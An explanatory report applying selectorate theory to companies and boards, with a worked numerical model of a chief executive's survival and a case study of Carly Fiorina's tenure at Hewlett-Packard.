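# Selectorate Theory Applied to Companies, Boards and AI Firms

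## The theory in brief and how its terms translate to an organization

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how leaders stay in office. It starts from the observation that every president, king or chief executive depends on some group of people who could remove the leader by withdrawing their support. Applied to an organization, the theory can be used to work out who could remove its leader and what keeps them from doing so.

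Four political scientists, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, set out the full theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They wanted to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while leaders who preside over corruption, war and misery often keep it. Roughly, they argue that a leader who depends on very few people does better by paying those few than by governing well. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith adapted the mathematics to firms in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud* (2004), which models a chief executive who wants above all to keep the job, whereas the usual economic account has an unchecked manager maximizing pay. Their popular version of the theory, *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), covers companies and sports federations alongside dictatorships.

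### The basic terms

The theory uses two numbers, S and W, to describe any organization. S is the size of the selectorate, the people who have a say in choosing the leader and whom a leader could bring into the winning coalition. W is the size of the winning coalition, the members of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in office.

*The Logic of Political Survival* defines the selectorate by two conditions. Members have the qualities that an institution requires of those who choose its leader, and those same qualities are necessary for access to the private benefits the leader hands out. Someone who can vote but has no conceivable way to get those benefits meets only the first condition, which causes some difficulty later in this report, when the voters are small shareholders.

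*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives an example from medieval England. When Richard I died in April 1199, 197 barons and the pope had to choose among three candidates for the throne. Those 198 people were the selectorate, because nobody else had a say. If a bare majority was enough to make a king, W, the size of the winning coalition, was 100.

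Leaders win support with two kinds of reward. Private goods, such as a monopoly, a bribe or a well-paid post, go only to members of the coalition. Public goods reach everyone in the organization's constituency, whether or not they back the leader; for a country these include national defence and the rule of law. Which kind works better depends on the size of the coalition, W. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000 who could spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person. If the leader has 10 supporters, each could instead receive $100 and would prefer the money. With 100 supporters, each would receive only $10 and would prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when there are 50. Real policies usually mix the two, since a defence contract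 protects the whole country and also enriches the contractor, but the mix shifts towards public goods as W grows.

Whether supporters stay loyal depends on what they would expect from a rival. A rival who makes one of them a generous offer needs that person today, but once in office can rebuild the coalition from anyone in the selectorate. The model treats every member as equally likely to get a place, so the defector's chance of lasting inclusion is W/S. For an English baron in 1199, that would be about one half. Where ten generals keep a ruler in power and a million party members could replace them, it is one in 100,000. The loyalty norm is the reluctance to defect that follows from these odds, and it is strongest when W/S is small.

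The worry is realistic. Fidel Castro appointed 21 ministers in January 1959, just after the Cuban revolution. Twelve had resigned or lost their posts by the end of the year, and four more went in 1960, according to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Holding On To Power* (2024), an extract from the updated *Dictator's Handbook*. A sitting leader's promises are more believable than a rival's because the leader has already sorted the reliable supporters from the rest. In later work, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith let leaders learn gradually which supporters are reliable. Supporters who survive several reshuffles grow surer of their place, so the leader can keep them with smaller rewards, as Bueno de Mesquita explained in a talk at Harvard (Growth Lab transcript, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, 2022).

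A leader's discretionary resources are what remains after paying the coalition the minimum needed to keep it loyal. They are largest when W is small and S is large. The theory predicts how much a leader can spend freely but is much less informative about what the leader will spend it on. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mention kleptocrats with secret bank accounts, but also Lee Kuan Yew, who spent Singapore's surplus on successful public works, and Kwame Nkrumah, whose equally civic-minded programme in Ghana failed.

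So W and S have separate effects. A monarchy and a rigged-election autocracy can have coalitions of the same size and both reward them with private goods, but the king has few possible replacements for a disloyal noble, so he must pay more for loyalty. A family firm and a listed company can differ in the same way, even if their boards are identical.

### Fitting the popular book's three groups to S and W

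*The Dictator's Handbook* divides people into three groups, while the formal theory has two. The nominal selectorate, or "interchangeables", is everyone with a legal say in choosing the leader. The real selectorate, or "influentials", is the group that actually chooses. The winning coalition, or "essentials", is the same group as in the formal theory, and its size is W.

It is harder to tell which group S refers to. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain why small rewards keep supporters loyal in some systems, they compare essentials with interchangeables, which makes S the nominal selectorate. The real selectorate has no symbol in the basic model, but the concept is useful where votes are indirect or come in blocks. In the Soviet Union, for example, every adult could vote, but voting members of the Communist Party made the actual choice.

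Companies have this problem. Farnam Street's *Why Bad Behavior is Almost Always Good Politics*, a summary of the popular book, gives small shareholders as an example of the nominal selectorate, big institutional shareholders as the real one, and a handful of directors and senior managers as the coalition. An invented company might have 12 essentials, two million shareholders and 40 institutions that together hold most of the votes. If S is all the shareholders, W/S is 0.000006 and the theory predicts almost unshakeable loyalty. If S is the 40 institutions, W/S is 0.3, which is much closer to the ratio in a monarchy.

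Neither count is obviously right. A retiree with 50 shares can vote but has no realistic prospect of a board seat, which is a reason to use the smaller number. But a chief executive who wants to replace a troublesome director can look well beyond the 40 largest holders, and this supply of replacements makes supporters nervous. It seems best to work out the ratio both ways and to put little weight on a conclusion that holds under only one count.

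### How companies choose and remove their leaders

Shareholders elect the board of directors, normally with one vote per share at an annual meeting. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and sets the terms of the job. The chief executive runs the company and usually picks the other senior managers.

Shareholders formally elect the board, but the board nominates the candidates for its own seats, and they almost always run unopposed, according to IMD's *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship*. Workers usually have no vote, though German law gives employees seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. Shareholders who want a choice of candidates have to nominate their own and campaign for them in a proxy contest. The law professor John Coffee, in a 2025 working paper whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *Bossing the Corporation*, describes a record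 number of such contests and a record number of chief executives resigning because of them. Yet activist funds that fought a contest generally won few seats, and only in a clear minority of cases. Funds that negotiated with management often got meaningful changes to the board, which suggests that much of the vote's influence comes from the threat of a contest.

Two legal forms complicate this translation, and both matter for AI companies. The first is multi-class shares, where some classes carry more votes than others for the same economic stake, or carry votes with no stake at all. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder then has 100 votes for every 90 held by others, about 53% of the total, and can choose the board alone.

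A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. This changes the directors' duties but does not by itself give anyone new a vote, so S and W can stay the same.

### Companies, associations and nonprofits side by side

The terms apply to other organizations with some adjustment. The nonprofit in the table has a board that fills its own vacancies. A nonprofit whose charter gives members a vote belongs in the middle column.

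| Term | Listed company | Member association | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Chief executive | President or secretary-general | Executive director |
| Selectorate (S) | Shareholders with votes | Members, or the delegates they send | Board members |
| Winning coalition (W) | A board majority and a few senior managers | Enough delegates or committee members to carry the vote | A board majority |
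| Private goods | Salary, board fees, perks, stock options | Paid committee posts, travel, grants to a delegate's own organization | Jobs, contracts, the standing that a board seat brings |
| Public goods | Dividends and share-price growth | Lower dues, better services for every member | Services to the people the charity exists to help |

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call dividends public goods in their paper on fraud because a company cannot pay them to favored shareholders without also paying other holders of the same shares. They concede that dividends do not meet economists' strict definition, because a dollar paid on one share cannot also go to another.

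The first step in analysing a member association such as FIFA (world football's governing body) is to establish whether the whole membership or a small executive committee picks the leader, because the two give very different values of W. Federo, Saz-Carranza and colleagues (2023), in *CEO selection in intergovernmental organizations*, note that research has largely assumed boards choose the chief executive, though they do not always have that power.

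Nonprofits are harder to fit to the theory. A board of nine that needs five votes to dismiss its executive director has a W/S of 5/9, so the loyalty norm should be weak and the director's position insecure. But *Board Capture in the Nonprofit Sector* (2025) examines executives who stay longer despite poor finances, and suggests that board members' lack of expertise and the way they supervise may contribute. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Who Really Governs and How* adds that nonprofits rarely have a clear measure of performance, so a board may not know that it has a reason to act. The pattern may also fit the theory if the executive director in effect recruits new board members, because the pool of replacements is then far larger than the nine current members and the true W/S is much lower than 5/9.

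### People who matter without a vote

The definitions above make W part of S, so only people with a say in choosing the leader can belong to the winning coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do not strictly follow this. They count a few senior managers among a company's essentials, yet a finance chief who is not on the board can vote on whether the chief executive stays only as a shareholder, and that vote is usually trivial.

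The formal coalition is the smallest set of people whose votes, under the charter and share rules, keep the leader in office. The effective coalition is the set of people whose support the leader needs in practice, whether or not they have a vote. An essential non-voter is a person or body that belongs only to the effective coalition. It has no vote, but its refusal to cooperate could force the leader out. A lender might qualify, or a group of engineers whom the company cannot replace. In a company that builds AI systems, it matters a good deal whether the engineers still qualify once those systems can do their work.

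### Are listed companies small-coalition regimes?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put "most publicly traded corporations" in the same class as rigged-election autocracies, because these companies have millions of shareholders but a group of essentials that often numbers no more than 10 to 15. In both settings, they argue, leaders can spend little to keep their supporters loyal and have enormous discretion. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the Carnegie Council's transcript of a talk by both men, Bueno de Mesquita applied this argument to the large bonuses that Wall Street banks paid soon after taxpayers had rescued them. The public was furious but could not depose the head of a bank, whereas the senior managers and directors who received the bonuses could.

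Some of the evidence fits. In a 1988 study that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite, Michael Weisbach estimated that chief executive turnover was only 6.1% even among the worst-performing tenth of firms by stock return. That estimate is old, though, and the recent resignations that Coffee describes suggest that the job has become less secure.

The analogy is also weaker in places than the authors' tone suggests. A large shareholder in the coalition gains more from dividends and a rising share price than from perks, so a company with a small W isn't necessarily run for private goods. The authors interpret Hewlett-Packard this way. The loyalty norm also works only on people with something to lose. A director with a fortune and three other board seats loses little by voting against the chief executive, unlike a minister who opposed Castro.

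The theory's record with countries also cannot settle whether it works for firms. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that the statistical technique behind the 2003 book's results produces omitted variable bias, so the effects credited to coalition size may partly belong to other features of democracy. A generally favourable review of the book from the Independent Institute complained that the authors sometimes seem to explain after the fact why historical events match their model. This mistake is also easy to make with companies, because after a boardroom fight almost anyone on the winning side can be described as an essential supporter.

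The order of the analysis is a partial guard against it, since the analyst has to fix the coalition before looking at the outcome:

1. List everyone with a vote on the leader, directly or through the board, and find the smallest group that could keep the leader in place.
2. List the essential non-voters, and say for each one how a refusal to cooperate would bring the leader down.
3. Measure W and S, from company filings where they exist.
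4. Check the method against organizations whose history is already known.
5. Apply it to the frontier AI companies, meaning those that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.
6. Forecast how the coalition changes as AI takes over the work of staff.
7. Judge each proposed safeguard by whether it changes who can remove the leader, or what it would cost them to try.

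## The model of a chief executive's survival, worked through with numbers

Counting W and S shows who could remove a chief executive, but not how much the chief executive must give those people to stay in office or how much is left afterwards. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith addressed both questions in their 2004 model of the firm, which is simple enough to solve by hand for particular values of W and S.

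### The contest for the job

In each period, which could be a year, the company has resources R to distribute. The chief executive can spend them on private goods, worth g to each of the W coalition members, and on an amount x of public goods. If each unit of public goods costs p, the budget is:

gW + px ≤ R

The chief executive keeps whatever is left, as salary or for any other purpose. Holding the job is also worth something in itself. A chief executive who loses the job and a challenger who fails to win it both get nothing.

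Each period has three steps:

1. The chief executive and a challenger simultaneously announce a coalition of W people and what they would spend on private and public goods.
2. The selectorate chooses between them. The challenger takes over only if fewer than W members of the chief executive's coalition stay loyal and all W members of the challenger's coalition support the change.
3. Everyone learns which potential supporters the winner likes best. The authors call these likes and dislikes affinities.

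The game then repeats indefinitely, with a new challenger each time.

Because the chief executive's coalition has exactly W members, the challenger needs to win over only one of them. People outside the coalition already prefer the challenger, since a new leader might include them. If S is 100 and W is 12, the 88 people outside the coalition can't remove the chief executive unless at least one of the 12 members defects.

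The affinities give the incumbent an advantage. The coalition already consists of the W people the chief executive likes most, so the chief executive has no reason to drop any of them next year. The challenger can outbid the chief executive this year by offering to spend all of R. But nobody yet knows whom the challenger likes, and in the model every ordering of the challenger's affinities is equally likely, so a defector has only a W/S chance of a lasting place.

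### The condition for loyalty

A coalition member who stays loyal gets the chief executive's package of private and public goods this year and every year after. A member who defects gets the best package R can buy for one year. After that, with probability W/S, the new leader keeps the defector in the coalition and pays what the old one paid, because the new leader faces the same pressures. Otherwise the defector receives only the public goods. Members stay loyal if loyalty is worth at least as much to them as defection.

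Writing this in symbols takes three more terms. Let m be the amount the chief executive spends, v(m) the value to a member of the best package that costs m, and u(m) the value of the public goods in that package alone. The discount factor δ is the weight people put on next year's rewards compared with this year's, so with δ = 0.5 a reward counts half as much if it comes a year later. A member stays loyal if:

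v(m)/(1−δ) ≥ v(R) + [δ/(1−δ)] × [(W/S)·v(m) + (1−W/S)·u(m)]

The left side is the value of staying. The right side consists of the challenger's opening offer and the discounted value of the gamble. A chief executive who wants to keep as much as possible spends just enough to make the two sides equal.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith derive from this condition that a larger W forces the chief executive to spend more in total and shifts the mix towards public goods. Total spending has to rise because defectors have a better chance of a place in the next coalition, and they lose less by missing out when most rewards are public. A larger S lets the chief executive spend less in total, but the theory doesn't clearly predict how it changes the amount of private goods.

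Patience among supporters also helps the leader. A supporter who cares a lot about future rewards has more to lose from the gamble and will stay for less. In the earlier version of the model for countries, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe that patience is therefore "not a virtue" in citizens.

That earlier paper also limits the results to cases where W is at most (S+1)/2, roughly a simple majority. If replacing the leader takes a supermajority, the leader needs only S−W+1 supporters to block a rival's coalition and survive. On a nonprofit board of nine where six must agree on a replacement, the executive director needs four loyal members. Raising the threshold to seven would reduce that to three. So a supermajority rule for replacing a leader has the same effect as a smaller coalition.

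### A worked example

The numbers below illustrate the model and do not come from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's paper. Suppose a member values a package at √x + √g, so that each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. In the best package, private goods make up p/(W+p) of spending, and the public goods alone give a member W/(W+p) of the package's total value.

In each year after a takeover, a defector can therefore expect a fraction A of what a loyal member gets:

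A = W/S + (1−W/S) × W/(W+p)

The first term is the chance of a place in the new coalition. The second covers the public goods that a defector receives even without one. With the two sides of the loyalty condition equal, it simplifies to v(m)(1−δA) = (1−δ)v(R). The value of a package rises with the square root of its cost, so squaring gives the share of resources that the chief executive must spend:

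m/R = ((1−δ)/(1−δA))²

With δ = 0.5 and p = 100, the results are:

| W | S | Private goods as a share of spending | Share of R the leader must spend | Share of R left to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 97% | 27% | 73% |
| 12 | 100 | 89% | 31% | 69% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% | 56% | 44% |
| 12 | 40 | 89% | 38% | 62% |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 89% | 28% | 72% |

If the company in the second row has $1 million to distribute, the challenger could offer about $74,400 to each of 12 supporters, plus $107,000 of public goods. The chief executive pays each supporter about $23,300 and spends $33,600 on public goods. With money measured in thousands of dollars, the chief executive's package is worth 5.41 a year to a supporter, and the challenger's opening offer is worth 9.66. At this discount rate, staying forever is worth twice 5.41, or 10.82. Defecting brings 9.66 now and a gamble worth 1.16, which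 also adds up to 10.82. The supporter turns down more than three times the cash because the chief executive's payments will continue.

Coalition members are worse off as W grows, up to a point. The private payment to each member falls from about $85,800 with a coalition of 3 to $7,500 with a coalition of 50. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond some turning point members start to gain from a larger coalition, because the leader has to work harder to keep them. In this example, the turning point comes when W reaches 50. With δ = 0.9 it would come at about 23. Directors on a small board therefore have a reason to side with the chief executive against enlarging the board, even though a larger one would benefit other shareholders.

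The size of the selectorate matters less in this example than Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest. They compare a company with 100 shareholders and one with a million, each with about 12 insiders, and conclude that the second company's chief executive faces little risk of removal even after appalling performance. But in this example, going from 100 shareholders to a million reduces the necessary spending only from 31% to 28%. A supporter with a 12% chance of a place among the insiders already expects to be left out, so reducing that chance to almost zero makes little difference. Changes in the size of the selectorate have more effect when it is small.

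This helps with the counting problem in the previous section, where a company with 12 essentials had either 40 institutional selectors or two million shareholders. W/S is 50,000 times larger with the first count than with the second, but the leader must spend 38% of resources with the first and 28% with the second.

The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because they depend heavily on δ and p. If δ rises to 0.9, which seems more realistic for directors thinking a year ahead, the chief executive in the second row needs to spend only 1.5% of R, which is too little to satisfy any real board. Lowering p has the opposite effect. Setting p at 100 makes public goods so expensive that nearly all the rewards are private, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put the private share in the average firm at about 4%, with market value counted among the public goods. A p of 0.5 would reproduce that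 4%, and with δ back at 0.5 the chief executive would have to spend 93% of R, because supporters who get most of their rewards as ordinary shareholders lose very little by being left out of the next coalition. These changes don't alter the direction of the two main results, but the claim that chief executives have enormous discretion holds only if private goods are a large part of what insiders receive.

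### How the model differs from principal-agent theory

Most economists who study corporate governance use principal-agent theory. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. In a company, the shareholders are the principal and the managers are the agent. Agency costs are what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behavior, and the principal's loss from the agent's decisions that still diverge from the principal's interests.

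Whereas this theory assumes that managers maximize their pay, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that managers put keeping their jobs first, because a job provides income for years and because managers value being in control. They therefore argue that executives commit accounting fraud to avoid dismissal after poor results, and only rarely out of greed.

The contrast is a little unfair to agency theorists. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) traces four complaints about managers through the literature: too little effort, perquisites, excessive growth, and self-dealing, of which excessive pay is only one form. Some agency theorists also study job security directly. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes managers who choose investments that depend on their own skills, so that they become expensive for shareholders to replace.

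The selectorate model can represent this kind of entrenchment. A challenger who would run the company less well at first has less than R to offer. If the challenger could raise only 80% of R for the opening offer, and nothing else changed, the chief executive with 12 supporters and a selectorate of 100 would need to spend 25% of R instead of 31%.

The selectorate model's chief executive also cares about money and, once the coalition is loyal, takes everything that is left, just as a greedy manager would. Agency theory and the selectorate model differ more in who sets the limit. In agency theory, shareholders or a board acting for them try to write a contract that makes the manager serve their interests. In the selectorate model, a small group of insiders sets the limit, and they may benefit from the same arrangements that hurt the other shareholders.

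In a hypothetical case from Ma and Shleifer, a chief executive owns 5% of a company worth $1 billion and is considering a $100 million project that will earn nothing back. The project would cost the chief executive $5 million personally. Ma and Shleifer doubt that the prestige of a larger company is worth that much, so they expect the chief executive to turn it down. Someone using selectorate theory would also ask whether a director or division head wants the project, and whether that person's support is essential, because a chief executive might accept a $5 million loss to keep a job worth more.

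The two approaches also suggest different remedies. Agency theorists have recommended incentive pay, takeovers, debt or stronger legal protection for investors, depending on which problem they think is most serious. *Dictator's Handbook V* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2011) argues that insiders will keep prospering at everyone else's expense until listed companies change how they are governed, which in its model would mean a larger W or a smaller S.

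Pay data alone cannot settle which account is better, because both can link security to high rewards. *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman, 2025) estimates an agency model in which replacing a chief executive is costly. Because the threat of dismissal is weak, firms rely more on performance pay, and Lyman estimates that removing entrenchment would cut average pay by 9.1%. A selectorate theorist would also expect a secure chief executive to take more, but would attribute this to supporters being cheap to keep. Lyman also finds that board independence has minimal effect on entrenchment, so anyone estimating W should be slow to assume that independent directors are demanding.

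### How well the assumptions fit real companies

The most obvious mismatch is that the chief executive in the basic model never loses, because the chief executive knows exactly what the challenger can offer and always matches it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say they chose this version because they were more interested in what a chief executive can do to avoid falling than in when one falls.

Real chief executives lose their jobs fairly often. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) covers large and mid-sized US companies, along with some smaller ones, from 1993 to 2011. About 11.7% of chief executives left each year, ranging from about 8% in the best-performing tenth of companies to about 18% in the worst. By comparing turnover at different levels of performance, Jenter and Lewellen estimate that poor performance caused 38% to 55% of all departures. Earlier studies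 had classified only 13% to 21% as forced, partly because they tended to count anyone near retirement age as leaving voluntarily. The job therefore looks much less secure than it did in Weisbach's older estimate.

Turnover doesn't always follow performance so closely. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) reports that in 2025, chief executives changed at 14% of S&P 500 companies in the bottom quarter by shareholder return and at 12% of the rest, up from 7% the year before for the better performers. The increase may already have eased. O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* counts 30 chief executive changes in the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, down from 36 in the same months of 2025.

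Bueno de Mesquita and Smith partly address dismissals by treating the leader's unspent resources as a reserve. A chief executive who keeps 73% of R can make up for a bad year more easily than one who keeps 44%. But in the worked example, m/R does not depend on R. A recession that halves the company's resources also halves what a challenger can offer, so the chief executive is no less safe. A setback should matter only if a rival could avoid it.

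A later version of the theory does allow leaders to fall. In Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita's *Political Life Cycles* (2023), coalition members see how the leader has performed on other issues before they decide whether to stay loyal, and a bad enough shock can make them desert. In the same model, supporters' places become safer as the leader learns whom to drop. Suppose the leader would want to keep half of the original supporters and identifies 30% of the others each year. A supporter's chance of losing their place would then be 15% at the end of the first year and about 4% at the end of the sixth. *Political Life Cycles* predicts, and finds in data on countries, that leaders provide fewer benefits the longer they stay, and that a growing share of those benefits is private.

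If companies worked the same way, chief executives would become safer in their jobs with time. Jenter and Lewellen find only a modest effect. The yearly rate of departures caused by poor performance falls from 7.0% in a chief executive's second year to 5.3% from the seventeenth year onwards.

Boards also differ from the model in that they can dismiss a chief executive before looking for a successor, whereas the model's challenger must have W supporters ready before the incumbent can fall. When Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues dropped this requirement, they found that leaders recruit more than W supporters, so that one defection is not enough to bring them down, but the effects of W and S on spending stay much the same.

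Shareholders' ability to sell causes more trouble for the model. Unlike citizens, shareholders can sell their votes to someone who is collecting enough of them to replace the leadership. Jensen and Meckling define the private corporation partly by its owners' ability to sell their claims, generally without anyone else's permission. A bidder who buys a majority of the shares can replace the board without persuading any current director to defect. The incumbent loses their main advantage because the sellers receive cash immediately and don't need to trust a promise about the future.

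Takeovers were once a serious threat. In the 1980s, 28% of the 500 largest US companies lost their independence, according to figures that Ma and Shleifer cite, although many managers responded by adopting takeover defenses. Shareholders can also put pressure on a board by selling when nobody is bidding for the company. Jenter and Lewellen found large increases in performance-related chief executive turnover around the times when institutional investors sold out and around activist campaigns.

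Directors' legal duties limit what a chief executive can offer them. In the model, leaders can divide R as they like, but US managers have a fiduciary duty to put shareholders' interests before their own. Ma and Shleifer credit this duty and securities law with helping to contain self-dealing in the United States. In the model, a cap on private goods weakens loyalty because it narrows the gap between being inside the coalition and being outside it. If the law eliminated private goods, a defector would lose nothing by being excluded, and the chief executive would have to spend all of R to stay in office. So the model probably overstates loyalty where courts enforce these duties strictly, and it should fit better in countries where they don't.

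The model doesn't apply to a chief executive who is also the majority owner. She needs nobody else's support to win a vote, so she has no loyalty condition to meet. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compare her to a sole proprietor, who has no reason to remove herself, and add that a stake well below 50% can be enough to win if small shareholders hold the rest.

A chief executive who owns more of the company has a stronger reason to care about its value but is also harder to remove. Studies that Ma and Shleifer review found that companies tended to perform better as managers' ownership rose over much of the range. Performance appeared to decline at very high levels, where nobody could challenge the person in control.

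## Listing the people with a vote: shareholders, directors and the Hewlett-Packard case

The model of the firm takes W as given, so anyone applying it to a real company must first work out W. The formal coalition is the easiest part to find, because listed companies publish most of the rules on who votes for what. The computer maker Hewlett-Packard is a good company to practise on because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith discuss its former chief executive Carly Fiorina at length in *The Dictator's Handbook*, and we can check their account against company filings, a court case and press reports.

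### Finding the formal coalition

The procedure has five steps:

1. Read the charter, the bylaws and the latest proxy statement, which US listed companies send to shareholders before a meeting. The charter lists the classes of shares and the votes each carries. The bylaws usually cover the size of the board and the rules for meetings, and the proxy statement names the candidates for the board.
2. Write down who can fill each seat on the board. It could be all the shareholders, the holders of one class of shares or an investor with a contractual right to a seat. When a director leaves in mid-term, it is often the remaining directors.
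3. Find how many votes it takes to dismiss the chief executive, to remove a director and to amend the charter or bylaws. Check who can call a meeting and how many people must attend.
4. Trace each route to the chief executive's removal and count the people on the shortest one.
5. Work out how many people the chief executive needs in order to block that route.

Steps 4 and 5 can give different numbers. On a board of 11, six directors can dismiss the chief executive, who also needs six votes to survive, including their own if they sit on the board. On a board of ten, dismissal still takes six votes, but five are enough to survive because a tied vote leaves the chief executive in office. The number needed to survive is the size of the formal coalition.

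These figures assume that everyone attends. Hewlett-Packard is a Delaware company, and under Delaware's default rule a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present can act for the board. As few as four of the 11 directors could therefore dismiss a chief executive at a meeting of six. But five directors would have to miss such an important meeting, so full attendance is the safer assumption.

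The power to amend the rules is easy to overlook. When one director resigned, Hewlett-Packard reported that its board had amended the bylaws to cut its own size from ten to nine. This lowered the number of votes needed for a dismissal from six to five.

Shareholders had a much less direct way to replace the chief executive. According to Hewlett-Packard's *Proxy Statement* (2005), the company had about 2.9 billion shares in January of that year, each with one vote, and a meeting could do business only if the holders of more than half of them attended or sent a proxy. Shareholders could vote for a candidate or withhold their vote, but not vote against anyone. Under the plurality rule normally used with this kind of ballot, an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Shareholders who wanted a new chief executive would therefore first have had to find rival candidates for the board.

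The company allowed cumulative voting, which helps large minorities. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and a shareholder can give them all to one candidate. To be sure of winning one seat out of n, a group needs just over 1/(n+1) of the votes. With 11 seats, 8.4% is enough to elect one director and 16.7% is enough to elect two. Under Delaware law, shareholders also cannot remove just one of these directors without cause if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that person.

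For a private company, the shareholders' agreement matters as much as the charter because investors often use it to secure board seats. Some AI companies have more unusual arrangements.

### Why share percentages mislead

Shareholders with different percentages of the votes can have the same power. Suppose four people own a company, with 35%, 25%, 20% and 20% of the votes, and decisions need a simple majority. The holder with 25% has exactly the same power as each holder with 20%.

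The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a better measure in 1965. The Banzhaf index starts from a list of every combination of voters that could win. A voter is critical to a combination if it would lose without them. A voter's index is the number of combinations to which they are critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters.

The four holders are labelled A, B, C and D, in order of size. Eight combinations of them have more than 50% of the votes. A is critical to six, the three in which it joins one other holder and the three in which it joins two. Each of the others is critical to only two, its pair with A and the combination of B, C and D. That makes 12 critical positions, so A has half of the voting power and the others have a sixth each.

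A shareholder with 50.1% of the votes can decide any majority vote alone, so they have all of the voting power and the formal coalition has one member. Small shareholders can have a larger share of the power than of the votes. If two people have 49% each and a third has 2%, any two of them can win, so each has a third of the power.

The index depends on the threshold, so the analyst has to calculate it separately for each decision. If amending the charter requires two-thirds of the votes, A's index falls from a half to two-fifths, and the others have a fifth each. But A can now block any amendment alone, because B, C and D have only 65% between them.

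The index also assumes that every combination of voters is equally likely, which is often false. If a group held 18% of the votes, 100 other holders split the rest equally, and each of the 100 voted by coin toss, the group would decide the outcome about 96% of the time. Real investors read the same news and often take the same advice, so they tend to vote together. A group of about this size opposed Fiorina's largest decision at Hewlett-Packard and lost.

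### Hewlett-Packard under Carly Fiorina

Fiorina took over in July 1999 with a board of 14 that she had not chosen. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that three directors were relatives of the founders, William Hewlett and David Packard, and three more were current or retired employees. The board's size then changed several times. The table assumes that everyone voted and that Fiorina voted for herself.

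| Year | Directors | Votes needed to dismiss her | Other directors she needed to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 2000 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 2001 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2002, after the merger | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith regard the smaller board as a political achievement. Fiorina needed the support of 6 of her 13 colleagues in 1999 and 4 of 9 in 2001, so she needed fewer allies but almost the same fraction of her colleagues. Any gain in her safety depended mostly on which directors had left. They included David Woodley Packard, a founder's son.

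In September 2001 Fiorina announced a merger with Compaq, a rival computer maker. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think she saw it partly as a chance to rebuild the board, since some of Compaq's directors would have to join. Walter Hewlett, another founder's son and still a director, campaigned against the merger alongside Packard. Shareholders narrowly approved it, and five Compaq directors joined six from the old board. If the five backed Fiorina, who had brought them in, she had a bare majority of six of the eleven votes, including her own.

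In 2004, directors' pay rose from $100,000–105,000 a year to $200,000–220,000, while the annual dividend stayed at 32 cents a share. The share price fell from $53.43 on the day before the company announced Fiorina's appointment to about $20 in February 2005, when the board forced her out.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute the dismissal to some directors' large shareholdings. For a director with more than 100,000 shares, a $1 fall in the share price outweighs an extra $100,000 in fees.

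But the directors they have in mind were no longer on the board when it dismissed Fiorina. Walter Hewlett sued to overturn the merger vote, and the board responded by not renominating him. CRN's *Judge Rules Hewlett-Packard-Compaq Deal Can Continue* reported that this left the company without a Hewlett or a Packard in its boardroom for the first time. Neither family had a member on the board when it dismissed Fiorina almost three years later. The families could still have pressured the directors from outside, but that would be a different explanation.

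Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also misdescribe the proxy fight. They write that Hewlett and Packard tried to defeat the board's candidates at the annual meeting. The Delaware Court of Chancery describes a campaign against the merger, which shareholders voted on at a separate meeting on 19 March 2002. Losing that vote would have damaged Fiorina but would not have removed her or any other director.

The families, their foundations and their allies held about 18% of the voting shares, and the merger won 51.4% of the votes cast. If the whole group voted against it, at least about 63% of the other votes cast were in favor. An analyst who had counted the founders' heirs as essential to Fiorina's survival because of that 18% would have been wrong in 2002.

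The book's account of the share price also looks doubtful. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that the shares rose on news of the merger, peaked in December 2001 and lost their gains when the founders' sons declared their opposition. But Quimbee's *Hewlett v. Hewlett-Packard Co*, a summary of the court case, says the shares had a quick and material drop when the companies announced the deal. And according to the court's final judgment (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2002), Walter Hewlett had declared his opposition by 6 November, before the December peak.

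A further claim, that all the leading "coup makers" had left within a year of Fiorina's dismissal, is wrong if either Thomas Perkins or Patricia Dunn led the coup. According to Hewlett-Packard's *Form 8-K* (2005), the board elected Perkins, a venture capitalist, as a director on 7 February 2005, days before the company replaced Fiorina. An order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, shows that he was still a director in May 2006, when he clashed with colleagues over an investigation into boardroom leaks. Dunn, who succeeded Fiorina as chair, was also still on the board.

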